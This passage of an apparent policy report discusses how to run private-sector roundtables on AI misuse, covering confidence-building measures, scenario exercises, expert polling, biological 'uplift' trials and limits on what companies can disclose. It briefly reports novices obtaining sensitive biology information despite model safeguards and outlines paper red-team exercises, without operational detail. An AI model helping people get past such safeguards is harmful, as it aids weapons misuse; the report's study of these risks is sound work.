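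*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) sets out the resulting measures. Some are for governments, such as crisis hotlines. Others are mainly for developers, who could publish documents on what their models can do and mark AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin. Companies and governments could also share incident reports, exchange datasets and tests, rehearse crises in table-top exercises, and conduct joint red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously.

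Shoker and colleagues gave two main reasons for preferring such measures to a treaty. First, the measures are voluntary and involve fewer parties, so they are easier to negotiate and to change as models improve. Second, companies treat research on safety and research on performance as largely separate, so they can share safety research without helping a competitor build a better model. The second reason applies well to marking AI-generated images but less well to tests of weapons knowledge, where some of the questions may be sensitive.

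The workshop produced concrete ideas quickly, perhaps because it brought together security specialists and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models). But the proceedings' 23 named authors all worked at companies, universities or think tanks in the United States, Britain or other Western countries. Some participants stayed anonymous, so the group may have been more varied. As far as outsiders can tell, though, people from one side of a rivalry designed measures that depend on the other side's trust. The proceedings note that the measures were not equally feasible and that the authors did not speak for their employers.

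Others have continued the work with wider participation. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, examined the subject for UNIDIR from a multilateral perspective. In February 2026 UNIDIR staff discussed such measures with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which holds an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua and David Edelman of MIT and Brookings then took part in a session on US–China norms at UNIDIR's June conference. These are academics and policy specialists, however, so the participant list still needs AI developers.

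### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI held the forum's first meeting online on 10–11 April 2024. The more than 25 participants included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. They wanted countries without advanced AI to help design safeguards. According to NTI, one participant said the benefits of AI will take investment but "the risks will come for free". At a later meeting, participants discussed NTI's white paper on how the forum should work and suggested pilot projects to protect biodesign tools, which are programs that design proteins and other biological components.

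Smaller groups do most of the technical work. One deals with biodesign tools and another with new risks and how to assess them, and they pass their results to the full forum for discussion. More than 50 experts, including some from major AI companies, attended two online sessions of these groups, according to NTI's *Risky Business* blog. Keeping to biology has helped because participants can discuss specific tools and safeguards, while the UNODA–SIPRI meetings had to cover elections, cyberattacks and robots as well as weapons.

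In 2025 the forum's work led to a public statement warning that AI could make biological attacks easier for people with little expertise and could let skilled attackers design pathogens worse than those in nature. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio in Canada and Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng in China. Anthropic's Anjali Gopal was the only signatory from a leading AI developer, but the signature did not commit the company, because NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* lists affiliations for identification only. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* sets out the accompanying recommendations: funders should consider biosecurity when they award grants, and governments should spread good practice through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives.

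NTI added a group on biological capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do things that might help someone misuse biology, in August 2026. NTI runs the group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and has invited evaluators from China, the EU, Britain and the United States. Many of these evaluators have little technical contact with one another, and their results for the same model can appear to conflict because they set it up differently. For instance, one evaluator may run a model at "high" reasoning effort and another at "max" without reporting the setting.

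The group plans to produce a common vocabulary, a research agenda and a template for reporting results. It will also try an exercise that other conveners could copy, in which all participants receive the same test result and explain what they would do about safeguards or release. The organisers then work out whether disagreements come from how participants interpret the evidence, what they assume about attackers, or how much risk their organisations accept.

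NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets unusually strict rules. NTI invites the members and does not publish their names. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, and participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or laboratory instructions. The group will not test or certify models or endorse a company's safety policies. These limits make it much easier for organisations in rival countries to attend, but they prevent the group from examining unpublished tests, which may contain the most worrying results.

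### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and others followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The summits attract decision-makers, which few roundtables can do. Several governments created national AI safety institutes after the first two summits, and leading companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

But a summit's subject depends heavily on its host and on politics. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes how the summits' emphasis shifted from safety to action and then to impact. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance criticised some of the safeguards that companies had adopted as partisan and harmful to innovation. Arms-control specialists who want to discuss misuse will find it competing for attention with economic growth, access to technology and many other topics.

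Size is another problem. Nearly 300,000 people took part in the New Delhi summit, according to NDTV's *Switzerland to Host Next AI Summit, Keen to Learn From India*. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) reports that 89 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, while IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* gives the number as 91 countries. DFRLab saw "gaping silences" in the text and wondered whether it would influence the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July. IAPP was more positive, and thought the talk of global cooperation and shared tools recalled the original summit at Bletchley.

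Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. A convener could hold a closed meeting alongside the Geneva summit, as UNIDIR did at A Coruña, because many of the right people will already be in Geneva. The meeting would need to be closed because participants cannot discuss failed safeguards frankly in a conference hall.

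### Missing developers: China and open-weight models

Boulanin and colleagues name six companies among those they consulted: Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics. All six are based in the United States or owned by a US company. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no Chinese developer. The project did reach Chinese universities to some extent, since participants from China attended its student workshops in Malmö, Tallinn and Lisbon.

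If no Chinese developers attend, the organisers cannot learn directly how those companies test for misuse or what they do when they find it. They also cannot tell whether a safeguard would reduce misuse or just lead attackers to switch to another model. Conclusions based on American companies' experience may look like American policy to Chinese officials.

Organisers have mostly tried to fill this gap with academics. RAISE's public members include researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and a Chinese disarmament ambassador spoke at the 2026 conference. They can explain Chinese policy but cannot change an AI company's products. NTI's evaluation group is a more direct attempt because it is open to organisations that develop or run tests, which may include AI companies. Its rules forbid members to exchange "technical data or technology". That wording resembles US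 export-control law, which suggests the organisers were trying to make participation legally safe for both sides.

The second group of missing developers publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release such models, so the two groups overlap. Some of the companies UNODA and SIPRI consulted also publish open models, but Boulanin and colleagues describe no session specifically for these developers.

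A roundtable that hears only from companies with closed models is likely to be too optimistic about controlling misuse. The companies in the series told the organisers that they could detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse with methods such as checking users' identities, limiting access by location, watching for suspicious activity and cutting off people who broke the rules. These methods work only while the company controls access to the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer see what they are doing, and its most useful decisions are those it made earlier about training data and whether to release the model at all.

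One possible remedy is to invite the platforms that distribute open models, such as Hugging Face, which took part in the 2023 workshop. Another is managed access, under which a developer gives a tool only to users it has approved. NTI's group on biodesign tools looks at this approach.

### Small firms and the Global South

SMEs make up the largest part of the AI industry in Europe. Without them, organisers may produce advice that only companies with large safety teams can follow. The separate UNODA–SIPRI roundtable was a good solution, but firms that accept an invitation from a UN disarmament office are probably more interested in misuse than most. A national business association or start-up incubator could help organisers reach the others. UNIDIR's open call for talks and posters is also useful because it lets little-known firms put themselves forward.

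Leaving out people from the Global South affects which risks participants consider important. Boulanin and colleagues found that worries about losing control of very advanced AI, or about AI replacing workers on a large scale, came most often from experts in the Global North. Experts from the Global South, and those who study it, often gave priority to economic inequality and to social and ecological damage that AI is already causing. People who worked in countries without a large AI industry also favoured international regulation more. A convener who invites 15 people from California and London will therefore get a different list of risks, and probably different recommendations, from one who also invites people from Nairobi and São Paulo.

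Organisers have made more progress on this gap than on the others. UNODA and SIPRI paid the travel costs of students from abroad. Kenya hosted regional consultations on military AI for Africa in 2024 and 2025, and UNIDIR published a report on views it collected across regions. RAISE has public members from Kenya, Ecuador, India and Pakistan, and NTI's forum includes experts from Nigeria, India and Jordan. At UNIDIR's 2026 conference, Ashlie Robinson of the Jamaica Artificial Intelligence Association argued that failures to govern military AI disproportionately threaten small island states. For the New Delhi summit, the first in the Global South, the Global Network Initiative and an Indian research centre brought in nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders.

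However, most of these participants are officials, academics or campaigners. Developers from the Global South remain rare, even though they may know best how people misuse AI in their own languages and markets. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* calls for engagement with all the world's AI hubs and with everyone from developers to affected communities. A single roundtable of 15 people cannot include all these groups, so the practical answer is to hold regional sessions with the same questions.

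Confidentiality makes all these gaps harder to see. RAISE has unlisted members, some participants in the 2023 workshop remained anonymous, and NTI keeps the membership of its evaluation group private. A convener can protect people's identities and still publish how many came from each region, type of organisation and size of company. UNODA already does something like this for its student workshops. It reported that the Lisbon workshop had 18 participants from 11 countries, eight women and ten men. For the 2023 dialogue with AI experts, it gave only the total number of participants and the four sectors they came from.

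## Planning the agenda and testing expert opinion

The EU mandate set four topics for the private sector roundtables: why international security and disarmament matter to companies, the laws that apply to AI around the world, how to build on the risk assessment that companies already do, and what other industries have learned from arms control. The European External Action Service also wanted the organisers to explore what incentives companies might have to reduce misuse. UNODA and SIPRI had six meetings to cover all of this, but a convener with a single half-day has to reduce each topic to a question that participants can answer from their own work.

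### From topics to questions

Discussing a real case, such as the criminal who used Claude Code for extortion, helps keep the first topic from becoming a lecture on the history of treaties. The moderator can ask participants which of their own products someone could misuse similarly, and who in their company would notice first. UNODA's *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the series, includes a useful follow-up question about whether the risk comes from a decision about development or one about diffusion, meaning how the company releases the product. Different people often make those decisions, and a company may have sent only one of them.

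The convener can send out a short table of laws in advance, because a lawyer going through each country's rules aloud would take up the whole morning. Participants can then use the meeting to discuss where the laws conflict or leave a company unsure what to do. UNODA's slides sort the rules into hard law, soft law and self-regulation. They also separate measures that enable technology, such as common technical standards, from those that limit it, such as export controls. The EU AI Act does some of both. Any such table needs checking before each meeting. For example, the slides still list the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

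Risk assessment deserves the most time, because companies know more about their own procedures than the convener does. UNODA teaches it in three steps. Developers first map what could go wrong, for instance with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. They then decide whether to accept the risk, reduce it, avoid it by stopping development, or transfer it to others. UNODA considers acceptance unlikely when the risk is to peace and security. Finally, they work out what they can fix themselves and when to pass the problem to their peers or to a government. This last step is probably the most useful to discuss at a roundtable, because an engineer may know the company's procedures well but not know whom to contact outside it.

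One speaker from the chemical or biotechnology industry can introduce the fourth topic in ten minutes. The speaker should describe a particular practice, what it cost and whether it worked. Discussing the cost leads naturally to incentives.

### A model half-day agenda

The agenda below is an example, not one that UNODA and SIPRI used. It is designed for an online meeting of about 12 company representatives, the organisers and one outside speaker.

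| Time | Session | What the organisers should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–09:10 | Purpose, confidentiality and note-taking | Agreement on the rules |
| 09:10–09:20 | First poll, which participants answer privately | Opinions before the discussion |
| 09:20–09:50 | Why disarmament matters to firms: one real case of misuse | A list of exposed products and likely misusers |
| 09:50–10:15 | Legal environment, using a table sent in advance | A list of conflicting or unclear duties |
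| 10:15–10:30 | Break | |
| 10:30–11:30 | Scenario exercise in small groups | The points at which a company could have stepped in |
| 11:30–12:10 | Existing risk assessment: would it have caught this case? | Gaps in current procedures, and possible fixes |
| 12:10–12:20 | Break | |
| 12:20–12:45 | Lessons from another industry, and incentives | One or two practices worth testing |
| 12:45–12:55 | Second poll, with the same questions | Changes of opinion |
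| 12:55–13:00 | Next steps | Names of people willing to continue |

The scenario comes before the discussion of risk assessment so that participants have a hypothetical failure to talk about. They can then say, without admitting to a real incident, that their own procedures would have missed it.

Small groups also save time. Twelve people who share a 40-minute discussion get a little over three minutes each. UNODA's slides allow 15 minutes for groups of four or five, so each person gets about the same time to speak in a discussion less than half as long.

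Time zones make online meetings harder to schedule than conveners may expect. When it is 1 p.m. in Geneva, it is 4 a.m. in San Francisco and, in winter, 8 p.m. in Beijing. A convener who wants Californian and Chinese developers in the same online meeting would do better to split the agenda into two-hour sessions on separate days.

Participants who are new to the subject need introductory reading beforehand. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) covers the basics. It is meant for teachers and students as well as practitioners, so product managers with little time will probably want an extract.

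### Scenario exercises

At the Tallinn workshop in February 2024, 18 students from 13 countries did red-teaming and blue-teaming exercises, in which the red team plays somebody who wants to misuse a technology and the blue team plays the people trying to prevent it. UNODA and SIPRI used the format again in Lisbon that June. Companies red-team real models, but a roundtable can do the exercise on paper.

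UNODA's slides contain no script for the exercise, so a convener has to write one. It could feature a company that sells voice-cloning software. In the first 15 minutes, the red team decides who it is, what it wants and what money and skills it has, then plans how to spread a fake recording of a candidate just before an election. The blue team runs the company. It sees only what a real company would see, such as a new account, a payment and a burst of activity, and has 15 minutes to choose a response. The red team then has 10 minutes to adapt, perhaps by switching to an open-weight model. Everyone spends the last 20 minutes discussing which measures came too late and who should have warned whom.

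The scenario should involve a product that no participant sells, so that company staff do not have to defend their own. The facilitator needs to stop anyone who starts to give working instructions. For biological or chemical weapons, it is safer to have no red team and to begin the scenario with a company that has just noticed a suspicious customer.

A written template helps the organisers compare the groups' answers. In separate online workshops funded by South Korea, students worked in small groups with expert facilitators and a model risk assessment tool. UNODA had them identify the risks of a particular use of AI, possible ways to reduce them, and people outside the development community to involve.

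Some exercises start after the attack. In May 2026 UNICC (2026), the UN's computing centre, ran a crisis simulation during Geneva Cyber Week for technology and cybersecurity staff from the UN and other international organisations. Participants had to deal with disrupted operations, misinformation, legal questions and reputational pressure all at once. This is good practice for crisis managers, but it gives them little opportunity to examine a company's earlier decisions about design and release, where responsible innovation is supposed to make a difference.

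A scenario can show how people would respond to a threat, but not how likely the threat is. Boulanin and colleagues report that before OpenAI deployed GPT-2 and GPT-3, its red-teaming concentrated on malware and misleading political content, and the company did not expect spam for dubious medical products. A convener could therefore use one ordinary scenario about fraud or spam alongside the dramatic one.

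### The expert poll in SIPRI's 2025 report

Boulanin and colleagues also polled experts in their multi-stakeholder dialogues, asking them to rate their concern about the misuse of AI in the cyber, physical and political domains from 0 to 5. They then asked what generative AI had changed in each domain. Participants could answer that it was game-changing because it introduced new threats, that it mainly expanded existing threats, for example by enabling more people to carry out an attack, or that it changed the character of existing threats, for example by making attacks harder to trace.

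| | Cyber | Physical | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated their concern 5 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Rated it 4 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Rated it 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rated it 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean rating | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Called generative AI game-changing | 9 of 14 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 15 |
| Said it mainly expanded existing threats | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Said it changed the character of threats | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Chose this as the primary concern | 6 | 5 | 10 |

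The group worried most about political misuse. Fourteen of 15 people gave it the highest rating, compared with only one of 14 for physical attacks, so the result would have held even if one or two people had changed their ratings. However, the political question was very broad, covering surveillance, deception and persuasion, so a participant might have been thinking of a government spying on its citizens rather than a fake recording.

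The answers about game-changing effects are much less conclusive. The results for the digital domain (9 of 14) and the political domain (8 of 15) are practically tied. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of the world's experts, the true share who considered generative AI game-changing for cyberattacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 84 per cent. The same calculation for physical attacks gives about 10 to 57 per cent, so the two ranges overlap.

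The participants were not a random sample, because the organisers chose whom to invite and those who accepted were probably more worried about misuse than most. Missing answers could also have affected the results. If 15 people were present and the four who skipped the physical question had all chosen "game-changing", the result would have been 7 of 15, almost the same as for politics. They may have skipped it because they knew little about physical attacks, but the published figures do not give their reasons.

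The last question, on what the international community's primary concern should be, drew 21 choices. Some people evidently picked more than one domain, so the ten choices for political misuse are not simply ten out of 15 people.

The wording also caused difficulties. Boulanin and colleagues based the three descriptions of generative AI on a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues about malicious uses of AI. The descriptions overlap, since a technology can both introduce new threats and expand old ones. A participant who believed generative AI did both had to decide which mattered more, so two people with the same opinion could have given different answers.

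A bigger weakness is that a "concern" rating combines how likely a misuse is with how bad it would be. Many analysts feared that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that it did not seem to have a dramatic effect on the results, partly because companies and policymakers took precautions. A participant who rated political misuse at 5 could say that this outcome confirmed the danger or that the danger was smaller than expected, so the rating cannot be used to check whether the experts were right.

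### How to run a better poll

Participants should give probabilities for specific events with a deadline. A convener might ask for the chance that, by the end of 2027, a court or electoral authority somewhere will annul a national election and cite AI-generated content as a reason. The convener can ask separately how serious the consequences would be. Two people who would rate their concern equally might put the probability at 5 and 60 per cent, leaving the group a specific disagreement to discuss.

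Stated probabilities also let the convener score the answers later. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better: for an event that never happened, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.36. One question is weak evidence of a person's judgement, so the poll needs several, and some should have deadlines within a year.

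The convener should ask the same people the same questions before and after the discussion, as the mandate required at the student workshops. At a roundtable, each participant can use a private code, which lets the organisers match the two sets of answers without learning who gave them. With so few people, reporting how many participants' answers moved up or down is more informative than comparing averages. A change would show that the meeting influenced participants, but not that their views became more accurate.

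People may also change their answers to agree with a confident speaker or a senior colleague. The Delphi technique, which UNODA's slides list among the methods for mapping risks, makes this less likely. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes over several rounds. Organisers can run the first round by email before the meeting.

Each participant should also state their field. When the organisers publish the results, they should give the exact questions, the number of answers to each and, if the groups are large enough to protect people's identities, the answers by field. The 2025 report did not break down its poll results by field, although its authors thought that a person's field strongly affected how they saw the risks.

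### Familiarity bias and biological weapons

When participants discussed the poll, AI experts tended to stress the new abilities that AI gives an attacker. Experts on a particular kind of threat compared AI with earlier technologies in their field and thought the overall difference was smaller. Both groups paid most attention to the part of the problem they knew best, which Boulanin and colleagues call familiarity bias.

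Biological weapons are the clearest example. AI researchers are typically very worried that a model could give somebody the knowledge to design, acquire or use one. Biosecurity experts are more likely to point out that an attacker also needs the intention, practical ability and money. States that ran biological weapons programmes in the past found the weapons difficult and expensive to produce. On this view, a chatbot that makes information easier to find, or lists the steps in a process, does not by itself change the situation.

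The two groups are partly answering different questions. A model might greatly improve a beginner's knowledge but hardly change the number of people able to carry out an attack. A moderator can ask which obstacle each speaker has in mind and what evidence would change their opinion. Researchers have already produced some of that evidence in trials that measure "uplift", the extra help people get from AI compared with the internet alone.

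### How much AI models help novices

In January 2024, the US research organisation RAND published an early study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Teams played attackers planning a large-scale biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Access to a model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. Boulanin and colleagues cite the study alongside the biosecurity experts' arguments. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the teams used 2023 models and only had to produce a plan on paper.

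By 2025 models had become much better at answering difficult questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with practical problems in virus research, the leading model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran trials in which the model gave novices notable help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. But testing a model alone does not show what a person can do with it, and earlier trials with people sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

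Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a larger study of work done on a computer. They recruited ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 with a technical background who could program. None had much experience of complex biological experiments. Participants used either several AI models or only the internet to work on eight sets of tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest.

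Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests the experts had taken. The models often did better still on their own, which suggests that participants did not know how to use them well or sometimes ignored good answers. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

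These results support the AI researchers' concern about knowledge, with some caveats. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them was not entirely fair. Some of the novices had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. Every task took place on a computer.

The main laboratory trial had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that simulated the process of producing a virus. The staff judging the results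 did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group had slightly higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

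So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, two of the obstacles that biosecurity experts emphasise. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial.

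Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted the result in numbers, so their error can be measured. On average they expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish. They overestimated both groups, the AI group by much more. A roundtable could ask its participants for the same kind of forecast about the next trial.

The participants' own opinions were also unreliable. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by watching and doing.

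*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, makes that explanation less convincing. It looked at one task that began with choices people could make entirely at a computer. The models often gave bad advice, and only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group made the right choices in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded in the laboratory. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting the first choice right because it included those who had asked for the correct materials along with several wrong ones.

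On these figures, as many as 41 per cent of the people who started the practical work with a sound plan finished the task. The other participants might have been less skilled in the laboratory, so better advice would not necessarily have brought them to the same rate. But lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, so the 2025 result should not reassure anybody about current models.

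Biosecurity specialists are also less united than the dialogues suggested. In October 2026, Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that their profession risks relying too much on attackers' inexperience. They have about 60 years of laboratory work between them and believe that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. Their employer, SecureBio, works to prevent biological threats, so familiarity bias could affect them too, but their knowledge is not limited to AI.

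None of these trials measured whether anyone wants to carry out an attack, and all the main ones concentrated on novices. But in September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and has the practical skills that the novices lacked. A poll on biological weapons should therefore ask about beginners and trained scientists separately.

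## Deciding what companies can disclose

Companies hold much of the best evidence about misuse, including records of what people have tried to do with their models. They may be unable to share it because it is dangerous, commercially valuable, illegal to discuss with a competitor, classified, or subject to export controls. A promise of confidentiality removes only some of these obstacles, so a convener should ask each company before the meeting what it cannot discuss and why.

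### Information hazards

An information hazard is the risk of spreading true information that could help someone cause harm. Instructions for making a weapon are the obvious example, but a company's account of how it tests its models can also be hazardous, because it may show an attacker what the tests miss. Publicity can also create an attention hazard by leading people to a dangerous idea that was already available but little noticed.

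Participants should agree in advance how much detail companies will share. A company can usually say what kind of misuse it found, how staff noticed it and whether their response worked, without sharing the user's prompts or the technical content. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, the researchers who showed that AI could design new toxic molecules published only the general logic of their experiment, and people in the field still cite their paper often. An expert on the relevant weapon should also read the meeting notes before the organisers circulate them, since remarks that are harmless individually can together give an attacker usable information.

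Companies can disclose more in general terms than they sometimes suggest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked research that could have supported biological weapons, and said no company had yet publicly shared evidence of such misuse (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). The announcement also covered cyberattacks and surveillance, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). If a company can tell the public this much, others can tell a closed meeting whether they have seen anything similar. A representative who cites information hazards to avoid even that question may be protecting the company's reputation.

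### Trade secrets and competition law

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, such as a training method or the details of a monitoring system. The law generally protects it only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so telling outsiders without a contract could weaken that protection. Companies usually address this with a non-disclosure agreement that also limits how recipients may use the information. Alternatively, each company can answer the organisers' questions separately, and the organisers can present the combined answers.

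Competition law applies whenever rivals meet, even to discuss safety. In both the EU and the United States, it forbids competitors to coordinate their prices, output or choice of customers, and even exchanging confidential commercial plans can cause legal trouble. A safety agreement to delay a type of model may restrict output, and an agreement to refuse the same customers may amount to a boycott. If a company offers to screen customers more strictly provided that its competitors do the same, the competitors would therefore need legal advice before accepting.

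The organisers can reduce the risk with a written agenda and a competition lawyer in the meeting. Participants can compare how they detect misuse, but should not discuss unannounced prices, release dates or plans for particular customers. Each company should then decide for itself what to change.

### Classified weapons knowledge

Secrecy rules can prevent the people best placed to correct a mistake from doing so. Boulanin and colleagues note that some people who test models for dangerous knowledge may need a security clearance, while others have one but may be barred from using what they know. A government weapons expert might hear a company describe a model's answer as harmless, know that it is not, and be unable to say so because the correction would reveal a secret. Nuclear weapons are especially difficult to discuss in the United States, where information about their design can be classified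 from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government.

Companies that work with classified systems also have to decide what they can disclose. In June 2026, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had already mentioned the tests at a public hearing, but Anthropic and the National Security Agency declined to comment. Participants at a roundtable that month might have learned less about the tests from Anthropic than from the news.

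One remedy is to do the secret work elsewhere and bring only an unclassified result to the meeting. Governments have been building places for such work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, announced a cloud computing environment for secret nuclear data that it set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). This may help a company whose staff have security clearances, but a UN office cannot hold an international roundtable there.

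### Export controls when foreigners attend

Under US rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the same room in California. An online roundtable with participants from several countries raises this problem from the start.

The rules can also change between the invitation and the meeting. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Associated Press reported that the company disabled both models for all customers to comply, although it did not think the security concern justified the order. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to reverse it, arguing that other models could do similar work and that defenders needed the tools. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that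 by 1 July the government was lifting the controls. The order did not cover discussing the models, but while it lasted, Anthropic could not have let a foreign participant try one.

On 16 October 2026, China published its own draft list of AI technologies that would be subject to export controls. The 23 entries include some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through research papers or open-source releases. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but not letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)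 explains that exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, even though the list is not final.

The exemption lets Chinese developers attend fairly safely by speaking from published work. US rules also exempt most published information, so NTI's requirement that its evaluation group discuss only lawfully public material fits both countries' rules. A company can often free a finding from export controls by publishing it, but it should not publish a dangerous finding. Such a finding may therefore need an export licence or have to stay with people in one country.

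The table below suggests where different kinds of information belong. It is a starting point for a convener, not legal advice.

| Information | Public report | Closed roundtable | Other developers, under contract | Cleared government staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that a type of misuse happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General test methods and grading | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Exact test questions about weapons | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
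| A working way round a safeguard | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential prices, release dates or customer plans | No | No | No | Only if necessary |
| Classified weapons knowledge | No | No | No | Yes, if their work requires it |

### The Chatham House Rule and its price

The Chatham House Rule, named after the London research institute that devised it in 1927, protects people's identities but not the information they share. A manager can admit that a safeguard failed without seeing the company named in the newspaper, but the Rule does not protect trade secrets, hazardous details or classified facts. It is not a law, and the usual penalty for breaking it is exclusion from future meetings.

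Anonymity is also weaker in a small group. Boston Dynamics is the only robot maker among the six companies that UNODA and SIPRI said they had consulted, so readers could easily guess who made a remark about armed robot dogs.

The Rule protects speakers, but it also prevents outsiders from learning which company held a view, so they cannot hold the company to what it said. Boulanin and colleagues attribute opinions to "major AI companies" or to "several" representatives, and explain in notes that the Rule prevents them from being more specific. Suppose a company assures a roundtable that it would never weaken its biological safeguards, then does so a year later. The other participants would know that it had broken its word, but the Rule would forbid them to say so in public.

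Organisers can partly offset the anonymity of company comments. Boulanin and colleagues cite published statements by OpenAI and Google alongside the anonymous comments on regulation, so readers can at least compare the two. A convener can also end the meeting by asking each company whether it would put one of its statements on the record. Some companies already speak on the record outside the closed meetings. Boston Dynamics, for example, discussed the misuse of its robots on the UNODA–SIPRI podcast.

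### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In one closed session with UNODA and SIPRI, several representatives of major companies said they worried that details about tests or safeguards would help malicious users get round them, so they preferred to share such details only with other companies and relevant government bodies, such as the national AI safety and security institutes. They considered the Frontier Model Forum the most useful venue for exchanges between companies. They suggested that the institutes could provide formal reporting channels and become centres of expertise on national security questions.

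The Forum's popularity is unsurprising, because five of the six companies that UNODA and SIPRI named are members or belong to a member. The concern about hazards is reasonable, but the companies' preference also keeps critics in universities and civil society away from the evidence. Neither UNODA nor SIPRI belongs to the groups that the companies wanted to share with, so a convener like them should expect general lessons rather than technical details.

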